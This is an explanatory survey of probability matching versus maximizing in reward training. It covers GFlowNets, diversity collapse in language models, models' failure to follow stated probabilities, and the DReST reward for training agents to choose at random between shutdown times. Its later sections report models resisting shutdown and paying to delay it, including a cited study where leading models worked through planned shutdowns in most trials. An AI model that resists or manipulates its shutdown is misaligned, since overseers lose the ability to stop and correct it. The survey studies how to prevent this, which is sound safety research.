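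Suppose three molecules have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting with fragment X leads only to the first molecule, while starting with fragment Y leads to either of the others. Each fragment gets a flow of 1.0, so the network picks each half the time. After Y, it picks the second molecule 90% of the time. The final probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5%, in proportion to the rewards. If there were a second route to the first molecule, the flows along both routes would have to add up to 1.0, so the extra route wouldn't make the molecule more likely.

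This target also stays fixed during training, so a policy that moves away from it no longer satisfies the flow conditions, and further training pushes it back. But *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) notes that the network is guaranteed to reach the target only if training fully minimizes its loss, and that it's unclear how close networks get with realistic resources. Training for a spread of answers doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on some tasks. *FlowRL* reports an average improvement of 10% over GRPO on math benchmarks.

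Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which also leads to proportional choice, but for a different reason. In the light task, the average scaled reward is q × 0.7/q + (1 − q) × 0.3/(1 − q) = 1 for every mixture, so 70/30 is no better than any other. The agent settles at 70/30 only because its learning rule ignores how its policy affects the scaled rewards. Sinha and colleagues also consider adding a KL penalty, which moves the result toward the reference. With an even reference and b = 1, the agent would guess left about 60% of the time.

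### Comparing the targets

The next table gives three actions the rewards from the molecule example. For the exponential targets, the reference policy is uniform. Each cell lists the three actions' probabilities in order.

| Target | Original rewards | Average reward | Adding 1 to every reward | Doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | No change | No change |
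| Exponential, b = 0.1 | 73%, 27%, 0.01% | 0.97 | No change | 88%, 12%, 0% |
| Exponential, b = 1 | 43%, 39%, 18% | 0.80 | No change | 50%, 41%, 8% |
| Proportional | 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.91 | 40%, 38%, 22% | No change |

The exponential target depends on differences between rewards, so a designer has to choose b to suit the scale of the rewards. The proportional target depends on ratios, so it changes when the designer adds a constant to every reward, and it doesn't work with negative rewards. The two are closely related, since training a flow network with exp(r/b) as its reward would give it the exponential target.

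For a designer who wants an even split between two options, the main practical difference between the proportional and exponential targets is how much a small error in the rewards changes the split. If one option pays 1 and the other 0.99, the proportional target is 50.3/49.7. With an even reference, the exponential target stays close to even, at 52.5/47.5, when the penalty is strong (b = 0.1). When the penalty is weak (b = 0.001), the target is 99.995/0.005, so the agent chooses the slightly better option almost every time.

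## Do language models trained by reward keep a spread of answers?

Most language models trained by reward lose much of the variety in their answers unless the training objective preserves it. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its training text. Later training, including reward training, narrows the range of the model's answers, so correct answers become more common but less varied. When asked to choose between two options with stated probabilities, most of these models pick the more likely one almost every time.

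### What pretraining teaches

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual training loss is log loss, which leads a predictor in the light task to assign left a probability of 70%. Huang and colleagues note in their distribution-matching analysis that minimizing this loss brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the text.

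Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for their route-finding task, where a small model first learns from example routes. If the model's predictions depend only on the current point and the destination, the best solution takes each step as often as the examples did. For instance, if 30 example routes to a destination went from point X to Y and 10 went from X to Z, the best solution goes from X to Y 75% of the time.

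Reproducing the frequencies in text doesn't make a model good at choosing randomly. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that people asked for a random number favor 7, so a model that imitated human text perfectly would favor it too.

### Wrong answers and variety among correct ones

Entropy usually falls during reward training, but some of that drop is desirable. Huang and colleagues show that the entropy of a model's answers to a question has three parts. One is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, which is at most one bit. The others are the entropy among correct answers and the entropy among wrong answers, each weighted by how often the model gives that kind of answer. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones.

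Suppose a model's correct answers have 10 bits of entropy, as about a thousand equally likely answers would, and its wrong answers have 30 bits. If the model is correct half the time, its answers have 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 bits of entropy overall, where the first term is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct and the other two are the weighted contributions of correct and wrong answers. If it becomes correct 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the total is about 0.5 + 9 + 3 = 12.5 bits. Entropy has fallen by 40%, but the correct answers are as varied as before. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost useful variety.

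Comparing success in one attempt with success in many is more informative. Researchers use "pass@k" for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has a 20% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@20 of about 99%. If training makes the model solve half the problems every time and the rest never, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@20 falls to 50%.

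Moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones on every problem could only raise pass@k, so, as Huang and colleagues point out, it can't explain the reductions that several studies have reported since 2025. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on math problems for 20 passes through the data. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Models trained without a KL penalty were more accurate on problems like those in training, but their performance collapsed on a much harder set.

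The planning study used a one-layer transformer to find routes between points in a network of 100 points. It measured variety among correct answers directly, by counting the distinct correct routes the model found in 100 attempts at the same problem. Without a KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one route for each pair of points. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined as variety disappeared.

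In this experiment, a stronger KL penalty preserved more of the model's routes but lowered its training accuracy. The penalty stops valid steps from becoming very rare, but it also limits how much more often the model takes valid steps that the original model seldom took.

Q-learning avoided most of this trade-off. Wang and colleagues prove that its value estimates for all valid next steps converge to the same number. If one estimate drifts, further updates bring it back, so an even split between valid steps is stable in their analysis. The trained model kept its variety, matched the policy-gradient model's training accuracy and did better on new pairs. But this required feedback on every step. When Q-learning was rewarded only for a complete correct route, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

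### Attempts to preserve variety

Huang and colleagues tried a penalty that applies only to correct answers whose probability grew more than the average for correct answers in the same group. In the earlier example with correct answers at 40% and 20% and a wrong one at 40%, moving to 66.7%, 33.3% and 0% would incur no penalty, because the probabilities of both correct answers grew by the same factor.

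In experiments, this penalty at a strength of 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty at 0.3, and the model was consistently more accurate. But the penalty preserves the original proportions, so it wouldn't even out a lopsided mixture. It also can't prevent every side effect, because changing the probability of one answer in a neural network affects others.

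Other methods train the model toward a target distribution that depends on reward. *FlowRL*, which did better than GRPO on math benchmarks, learns the constant needed to turn rewards into such a distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL measures distance from the target by averaging over the model's own answers, so good answers that the model has stopped giving barely affect the measurement. This is a weakness in practice, but not a flaw in the target, because a model that matched the target exactly would minimize the distance whether it was averaged over the model's answers or the target's.

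Their alternative, DMPO, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share based on its reward, and adds a penalty to the usual GRPO loss for departing from those shares. If two sampled answers earn the same reward, the penalty pushes their average probabilities per token toward each other, which ordinary reward training does not do. But DMPO can balance only the answers that appear in the group, and a group of eight would miss an answer with a 1% probability about 92% of the time.

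Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimization problems such as finding short routes, which have many acceptable solutions but few excellent ones. On a measure of solution quality, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1%, or 43.1% and 38.4% respectively on a version with images. DMPO also did about 2% better on math. These results suggest that DMPO explored more successfully, but they measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of variety.

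*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a different approach, called mode-conditioned training. The model answers each prompt six times, each time under a different label, such as "You are role 1." An answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if it meets a quality threshold. Without the threshold, the model could earn the bonus with strange or irrelevant text.

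The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way and asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. It gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. A measure of how much its answers differed in meaning rose by about 156% across four open-ended benchmarks. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose, by 10.3 percentage points, so the model didn't lose ability as its answers became more varied.

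Without the labels, however, the model loses this variety and returns to its standard behavior. The label is part of the situation, so a model that gave one fixed answer per label would have a deterministic policy, like the agent that guesses left after a high tone and right after a low one. Its answers would vary randomly only if someone outside the model picked the label at random.

### Models asked to follow stated probabilities

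The most direct test is to ask a model to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, then repeat the request in many separate conversations. A model that follows the instruction will answer A in about 70% of them.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the instruction. It also described the distribution correctly when asked. Seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step instructions for sampling, helped little.

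In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with different probabilities and found a sharp threshold at 50% in all of them. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time.

Newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, four of the six always chose the more likely option. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did so in 46 of 3,840.

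This looks like maximizing, but the models had no reward to maximize. They were told to produce a mixture, and always choosing the likelier option doesn't follow that instruction. In a task with payoffs, the same habit would sometimes help, as it would in the light task, and sometimes hurt. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An inspector who did this perfectly would miss an attack 75% of the time. Each model inspected at least one server so rarely that an attacker who knew its habits would succeed at least 96% of the time.

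### Before and after later training

Comparisons with pretrained models suggest that later training makes this problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the actual and requested share of either option. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70% of the time has an error of 0.30.

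| Model | 70/30 task, pretrained | 70/30 task, after training | Five-task average, pretrained | Five-task average, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The average error rose in all three families. Llama improved on the 70/30 task but got much worse at flipping a fair coin. The pretrained models weren't reliable either, and all three failed both tasks with five unequal options.

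Reward training is only one cause. Mistral's developers describe its later training as supervised, meaning the model imitated example answers. Jang and colleagues measured another model, OLMo-2, after each stage of its training. Its average error rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised training, 0.411 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 0.442 after reward training on answers that a program could check.

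This last stage accounts for only about 15% of the total increase. The share rises to almost 60% if we also count preference training as reward training, since it pursues much the same objective as reward training with a KL penalty. More pretraining doesn't seem to cause the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 that received trillions of extra tokens, but no instruction training, had a slightly lower error than the original.

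### Immediate answers and reasoning

A model that answers immediately can randomize only through the probabilities it gives to the first token of its answer. Gu and colleagues examined these probabilities when models had to pick a digit from 0 to 9. The pretrained OLMo3-7B gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. With its reasoning turned off, the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

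Raising the temperature, the setting that makes token choices more random, can't easily correct such probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's log-odds in favor of one answer were sometimes above 14. Getting a 70/30 mixture from log-odds of 14 would require a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface allowed at most 2.

A model that reasons before answering can also randomize through its reasoning. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model gives it, so we can infer little about the overall policy from the probabilities at that point. If the reasoning led to A in 70% of conversations and to B in 30%, the model would follow a 70/30 mixture even though it put nearly all the probability on one answer each time.

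In practice, reasoning rarely produces the right mixture. Nemotron chose the less likely option 1,450 times when it answered immediately and only 46 times when it reasoned. Qwen3.8's average error across the nine probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points with reasoning. But reasoning doesn't always reduce variety. Qwen3, an earlier model, always answered 42 when Gu and colleagues turned off its reasoning and asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

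Foster's transcripts from matching pennies help explain why reasoning leads to fixed choices. In one version of the game, one option offered a larger prize, but the equilibrium was still to choose each option half the time. Models often calculated this correctly, then looked for a reason to prefer one option. In one reply, a model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose the option with the larger prize. When that prize was at its largest, the six models chose it in at least 95% of replies, about as often as people had in an earlier experiment.

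Averages can hide this determinism. When the prizes were symmetrical, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly half the time over 1,440 replies, because it always picked the option listed first in the prompt and Foster had alternated the order. The baboons that always touched the same part of the screen also seemed to choose at random.

An external source of randomness largely solves the problem of following stated probabilities. When Foster let models request random numbers between 0 and 1, the average error of the three commercial models fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, about what chance alone would produce. But the tool helps only if the model's policy is to use it. In matching pennies, where randomizing was left to the model, Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when one option offered more.

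### Seeing earlier answers

Models come closer to the requested frequencies when they can see their earlier answers, but their choices become predictable. Foster had six models make ten choices in a row between two options, with a stated probability of one half for each. Five of the six came close to an even split, but they did so by switching options on 80–99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, while fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

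The same thing happens when a model gives several answers in one reply. Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1." Random choices would include three or more 1s in about 18% of replies, but most models gave exactly one nearly every time. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that lists of samples from some models fit the requested distribution better than random samples would. Such a close fit is useful for describing a distribution, but it suggests that the individual choices aren't independent.

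### Two-option tasks with reward

In the tests above, the prompt states the probabilities. Models can also play a repeated game in which they learn from rewards listed in the prompt. Their weights stay fixed, so any learning happens within the conversation.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets for 100 rounds, repeating the game 200 times in each condition. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one 95–98% of the time at the lowest temperature. If they had chosen in proportion to the reward rates, they would have picked it 75% of the time, so they were close to maximizing.

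When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models mostly repeated the same choice. At the lowest temperature, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of games, and they switched after only 3–9% of failures. They settled on different planets in different games, so the average over all games could still be close to an even split. People given the same kind of task also averaged about 50/50, but with much less variation between individuals.

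Higher temperatures made the models switch more, but at the highest temperature Gemini's rate of choosing the better option in the 75/25 game fell to 65%, and some of its replies were invalid. The study didn't test pretrained versions of these models, so it can't show whether reward training caused their rigidity.

Older models sometimes appeared to match probabilities. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task where one option had a higher average payoff, but each option was the better choice in half of the rounds. After each choice, the models were shown the payoffs of both options. When the history was presented as an ongoing conversation, they chose the option with the higher average payoff 50–51% of the time, about as often as it was the better choice.

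But every one of those choices was the option that had given more reward in the previous round. The same rule produces exact matching in the light task, without any tendency to hold a particular mixture. People in the experiment chose the option that had given more reward in the previous round only 58% of the time, and they chose the better option in 65% of rounds.

### Training a model to randomize

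Reward training can also teach a model to follow stated probabilities if the reward depends on how often the model gives each answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way with GRPO. Each answer's reward is its target probability minus its share of the other answers in the group, multiplied by two. If the target is 70/30 and the model answers A 80% of the time, an A earns −0.2 on average and a B earns +0.2, so training makes A less common. If the model answers A 60% of the time, the signs reverse and training makes A more common. The target mixture is therefore stable while this training continues. DReST relies on the same principle.

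Arabi and colleagues measured how much the model's error exceeded a perfect random sampler's. Training removed 79% of this excess on most of the distributions used in training, 67% on similar distributions with new parameters, and 36% on five unfamiliar types. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following barely changed. In a separate run on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, the improvement was larger, but the general knowledge score fell by 2.1 percentage points.

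Two alternatives did worse. Supervised training on the target probabilities fit the training distributions better, but it lowered the general knowledge score by 10 points and the instruction-following score by 23. The other alternative gave every answer in a group the same score, based on how well the whole group matched the target. Subtracting the group average then left zero, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Comparing several smaller groups avoided that problem but left the typical error on the main training distributions unchanged.

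Arabi and colleagues didn't follow this with ordinary reward training, so we don't know how long the learned mixtures would last without the reward that maintains them.

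## Can an agent be trained to choose at random between shutdown times?

In small experiments, researchers have used the DReST reward to train gridworld agents and two language models to choose at random between an earlier shutdown and a later one. The language models also became less willing to give something up for extra time. The mixture is stable as long as training continues with a suitable version of this reward. If training switched to ordinary reward, it would favor whichever shutdown time earned more reward, and no one appears to have tested how long the mixture would last under those conditions.

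### Preferences between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Suppose an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The proposed agent always chooses two coins over one when both trajectories are the same length, but it chooses at random between a short trajectory and a long one, even if the long one has more coins.

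"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. A 70/30 split therefore counts as a lack of preference, as does an even split.

Choosing at random in this way differs from ordinary indifference. Someone who is indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with one coin should take the long run if it has two coins instead, but the proposed agent still chooses at random. Economists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, uses a theorem that explains why the problem is hard, and from it identifies incomplete preferences as a possible solution.

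### Why the agent isn't supposed to resist at random

An agent that chooses at random between early and late shutdown might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that these are different kinds of choice. In training, the agent's choice determines when it shuts down, but in the outside world no action makes any shutdown time certain. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of shutting down at the first step and a 99% chance at the second, while complying reverses those odds. Since either shutdown time could follow from either action, the agent can compare the actions separately for each shutdown time.

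In one example of this comparison, a test question from Cullen and colleagues, a model is drafting a speech. It can spend effort on making a later shutdown more likely, but that leaves less effort for the speech.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on changing it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

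An agent that maximizes its expected score changes the timing. The proposed agent leaves the timing alone because changing it lowers the score from 4 to 3 if shutdown is early and from 9 to 8 if it is late. Thornley calls this property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a lower score at each shutdown time in order to shift probability between them.

Random choice in training doesn't guarantee Neutrality. Thornley and colleagues derive it, and then the absence of resistance, from six further conditions.

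| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negative Dominance | An agent that prefers one gamble to another prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second |
| Acyclicity | The agent's preferences never run in a circle |
| Non-Arbitrariness | If the agent has any preferences between gambles that share only some lengths, it prefers a gamble that is almost sure to turn out better and can't turn out worse |
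| If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts | An agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to change their probabilities |
| Maximality | The agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest |
| Resisting Shutdown is Costly | For each way of resisting, some way of complying is at least as good at every length and better at one or more |

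The first three conditions extend the pattern from certain outcomes to gambles, so that the agent has preferences only between gambles with exactly the same possible lengths. Adding the fourth gives Neutrality. With the last two, the agent never resists shutdown when resisting has a downside.

The fourth condition matters most. Thornley and colleagues illustrate it with an ice cream shop that picks your flavor by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavors, you won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. They also expect training to teach agents to behave this way. For example, a robot that fetches coffee may pick either of two identical cups, but training will discourage it from spending its user's money to influence which cup it gets.

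In the coffee example, the user doesn't care which cup arrives, but users often do care whether an agent keeps working, because longer runs can get more done. Training on the speech task with ordinary reward would teach the agent to give something up for more time, since doing so raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5. The condition is plausible for an agent that has no preference about length, but we can't assume that ordinary training will produce such an agent.

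The argument also requires the agent to treat every length as possible, whatever it does. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent must do so, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. That is reasonable for an agent that reasons carefully about probabilities, but a language model that treats a 99% chance as a certainty might still see the decision whether to resist as a choice between two lengths, and choose at random.

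Thornley also derives a stronger property called Neutrality+, which covers actions that help at one run length and hurt at another. The agent adds up its expected results at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is, and picks the action with the highest total. In the speech task the totals are 13 and 11, so it again does not try to change the timing. It would accept an action that lost one point in a short run and gained three in a long one. Cullen and colleagues compare such an agent to a person who is certain that they cannot affect when they will die.

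### The DReST reward

DReST stands for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same task many times. Each play is a mini-episode, and a series of them is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a mini-episode of the chosen length.

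The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have been chosen so far under an even split. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen seven long runs and three short ones. The reward for the next long run is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and the reward for the next short run by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward, 1, before this multiplier is applied.

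The agent must not be able to see or remember its earlier choices, or it would learn to alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random. With two mini-episodes, alternating earns 1 + 1.054 = 2.054, compared with about 2.001 for choosing evenly at random. Thornley and colleagues therefore make the mini-episodes look identical to the agent. In the language model experiments, they repeat the same prompt 32 times. The repetition also rules out habits such as always picking the first option listed, because that option then leads to the same length every time.

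### The pull toward an even split

Suppose an agent always collects the best coins available and chooses the short run with probability p. In the first of two mini-episodes, either length earns 1. In the second, a length earns 0.949 if the agent also chose it in the first, and 1.054 if it didn't. Adding the average payoffs from both mini-episodes, the advantage of choosing the short run is

0.211 × (0.5 − p).

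If REINFORCE credits each reward only to the choice in the same mini-episode, it changes the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) times this advantage. The change is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so the even split is a stable mixture.

Longer meta-episodes pull the agent more strongly toward an even split. When λ is 0.9, the average multiplier in mini-episode i for a length chosen with probability p is [(1 − 0.1p)/√0.9]^(i−1). If an agent drifts to choosing short runs 60% of the time, the multiplier over 32 mini-episodes averages about 0.87 for short runs and 1.21 for long runs. At a learning rate of 0.01, the average gap from an even split halves in about five such meta-episodes.

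### Errors in the base rewards

In a realistic task, the designer may not know m exactly. Suppose the best short run has a base reward of 1 and the best long run has 1.05, again with two mini-episodes and λ = 0.9. The result depends heavily on how the algorithm assigns credit.

If each mini-episode is credited separately, the average payoffs, added over both mini-episodes, are 2.054 − 0.105p for short runs and 2.046 + 0.111p for long runs. They are equal at p = 0.037, so the agent chooses the short run only about 4% of the time. If the base reward for long runs were more than 5.4% higher, the agent would stop choosing short runs.

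If the rewards from both mini-episodes are credited to both choices, the agent instead maximizes its expected total,

2.046 + 0.119p − 0.216p²,

which is highest at about p = 0.27. Joint credit takes into account that a long run in the first mini-episode reduces the payoff of a long run in the second. Separate credit ignores this, which is the same difference in credit horizon that separates matching from maximizing in Seung's analysis. With equal base rewards, both methods settle at one half.

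More mini-episodes make the split much less sensitive to the error. The table shows how often the agent chooses the short run when the long run's base reward is 5% higher.

| Mini-episodes | Separate credit | Joint credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 27% |
| 4 | 35% | 43% |
| 8 | 43% | 47% |
| 32 | 48.5% | 49.7% |

### The theorem on optimal policies

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that, for every meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximizes expected total reward over the meta-episode is both maximally useful and maximally neutral. A maximally useful policy collects as much as possible in a run of the chosen length, and a maximally neutral policy chooses every length equally often.

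The claim about usefulness is correct, but the claim about neutrality fails for long meta-episodes. The main experiment used a λ of 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes. With those settings, an even split earns an expected total of 66.9, while choosing one length 68% of the time earns 67.6. An even split is no longer the best policy once a meta-episode has more than about 60 mini-episodes.

This is because the multiplier for a neglected length can become very large. After five short runs and five long ones, both lengths have a multiplier of 1. After ten short runs, the multiplier is 0.59 for a short run and 1.69 for a long one, an average of 1.14. An uneven history therefore raises the expected reward from choosing evenly in the next mini-episode, but the proof assumes that making an earlier choice more even never lowers later rewards.

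This error doesn't undermine the basic design. With separate credit, the even split remains stable however long the meta-episode is, because the length chosen more often always earns less on average. With joint credit, a designer can use fewer mini-episodes or a λ closer to 1. Thornley and colleagues already recommend balancing the two for another reason: very large rewards make training unstable.

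### Which kind of credit the experiments used

The language model experiments seem to have used separate credit. According to the appendices to the April 2026 version of their paper, Cullen and colleagues sampled four answers at a time and updated the model eight times in each meta-episode of 32 mini-episodes. When the model learned from an early group of answers, most of the later ones had not been sampled yet, so their rewards could not have been credited to the early choices. In the latest version, Cullen and colleagues train different models but use an adapted form of the same algorithm and the same number of mini-episodes, so they probably assign credit the same way.

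The method is less clear for the gridworld agents. Thornley and colleagues define the total reward over a whole meta-episode but don't specify how REINFORCE assigns it. Their agents split almost evenly, with an average entropy of 0.99 bits, whereas the best policy under joint credit would have had an entropy of about 0.90 bits. This is only weak evidence for separate credit, because the two policies differ by just 1% in total reward. Cullen and colleagues trained later gridworld agents with algorithms that spread credit over several steps, but they don't say whether that credit stops at the end of a mini-episode.

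### Gridworld agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on agents that kept a separate set of action probabilities for each situation in a small grid, which contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. After 131,072 mini-episodes, agents trained on ordinary reward pressed the button nearly every time, and their choice of shutdown time had an average entropy of 0.20 bits. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 bits, about what a 54/46 split would give. They collected 90% of the coins available in the episode length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

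Results were similar in eight other grids. One grid had two coins of equal value, the first available only in a short run and the second only in a long run. The DReST agents kept choosing both run lengths. Agents trained on ordinary reward always took the short run, so equal coin values were not enough to keep them choosing both.

Thornley and colleagues also tested unequal base rewards by leaving out the division by m. They kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Entropy stayed above 0.5 bits when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so the agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. This is close to what separate credit predicts. With 64 mini-episodes and a tenfold difference in value, an agent should choose the better length about 84% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.62 bits.

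Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks for 100 million steps with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C. They tested the networks on grids that were not used in training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Entropy (bits) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An average entropy of 0.75 bits corresponds to a split of about 79/21 if the agent behaves the same way in every grid. The agent could also reach that average by splitting its choices nearly evenly in some grids and nearly always making the same choice in others.

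The mixture carried over better to new grids when the training grids were more varied. In a shorter run of 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on 34 grids had an entropy of 0.52 on the test grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies, which brought the total to 976 grids, raised it to 0.81. For A2C agents, it rose from 0.44 to 0.75.

Other parts of training also encouraged some of these agents to randomize. The first experiment made agents take some actions at random, partly to prevent their entropy from collapsing, and reduced the share of these actions from 50% to 0.1% during training. The PPO runs included a small entropy bonus. But agents trained on ordinary reward had the same random exploration in the first experiment and a slightly smaller bonus under PPO, and their choices still became nearly fixed. A2C had no entropy bonus, yet its DReST agents were slightly more random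 than PPO's. DReST is therefore the main reason the agents randomized, although exploration may have helped them learn to do so.

### Language models

In the latest version of their experiments, Cullen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts and tested them on 500 prompts from different kinds of task. Each training prompt describes a task, such as writing a policy memo, with a default shutdown time and an option to request more time. The model can choose a better or worse result whichever shutdown time it picks.

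Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama with 78.9%. After training, the figures were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked. Average entropy, calculated separately for each prompt, was above 0.99 bits for both models. Their choices were therefore close to evenly split on individual prompts, unlike those of Gemma 4, which appeared balanced only because it always picked the first option listed. The smaller Llama model in the April version had no KL penalty during DReST training, so the reward could produce a mixture without one.

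These probabilities are for the models' immediate answers, and Cullen and colleagues read them directly instead of sampling replies. Foster found that models that reason first often settle on one option before answering, so this result doesn't show that a model would still randomize after reasoning about its shutdown time.

The more important test used 500 questions like the one about the speech to measure whether the models would accept a lower score to change when shutdown happened. Changing the timing always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

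| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

If training had only made the models more random, the probabilities would have moved toward 0.5. Qwen's went past 0.5, and Llama's moved further away from it. An earlier experiment on a smaller Llama model is weaker evidence that training did more than add randomness. That model's rate of influencing a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%, which random choice could also explain.

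On three sets of control questions, Qwen tended to change the timing when this raised the score at each length, was close to indifferent when it cost nothing, and was weakly against it when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. This roughly fits Neutrality. Llama was reluctant to change the timing even when doing so improved its work at every length. It may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown, which would be safe in these tests but would make it less useful. In the main test, paying always made a later shutdown more likely, so a weaker preference for long runs could also explain part of the drop.

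The remaining probabilities of paying are too high for a safety measure that has to work every time. A model that pays with probability 0.30 at each of five independent opportunities has an 83% chance of paying at least once. Developers could make the model always give its most likely answer, which would nearly eliminate paying on these questions, but this would also remove the random choice between shutdown times that training was meant to produce.

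### The cost in performance

Thorstad, who objects to the lost performance, also questions whether the shutdown problem is serious enough to justify it. In one experiment that Thorstad reviews, three leading models kept working through a planned shutdown in 88–95% of trials. Asking them to comply reduced this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third. A later study eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. If clearer instructions are enough, changing how an agent values time may not be worth the lost performance. But instructions are a weaker safeguard against an agent with goals its developers didn't intend, the case DReST is designed for.

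Cullen and colleagues argue that DReST requires little extra training. Training has to repeat each grid 32 times, yet the DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents on new grids within the first 10 million steps. In each mini-episode, the agent learns both to collect coins and to vary its shutdown time. They suggest that randomizing also reduced overfitting, since the gap between training and test performance was 49% smaller for PPO and 35% smaller for A2C. The evidence from language models is weaker. In the paper's April version, a small model took much longer to become fully useful with DReST than with ordinary reward, and the latest version doesn't compare DReST models with models trained on ordinary reward.

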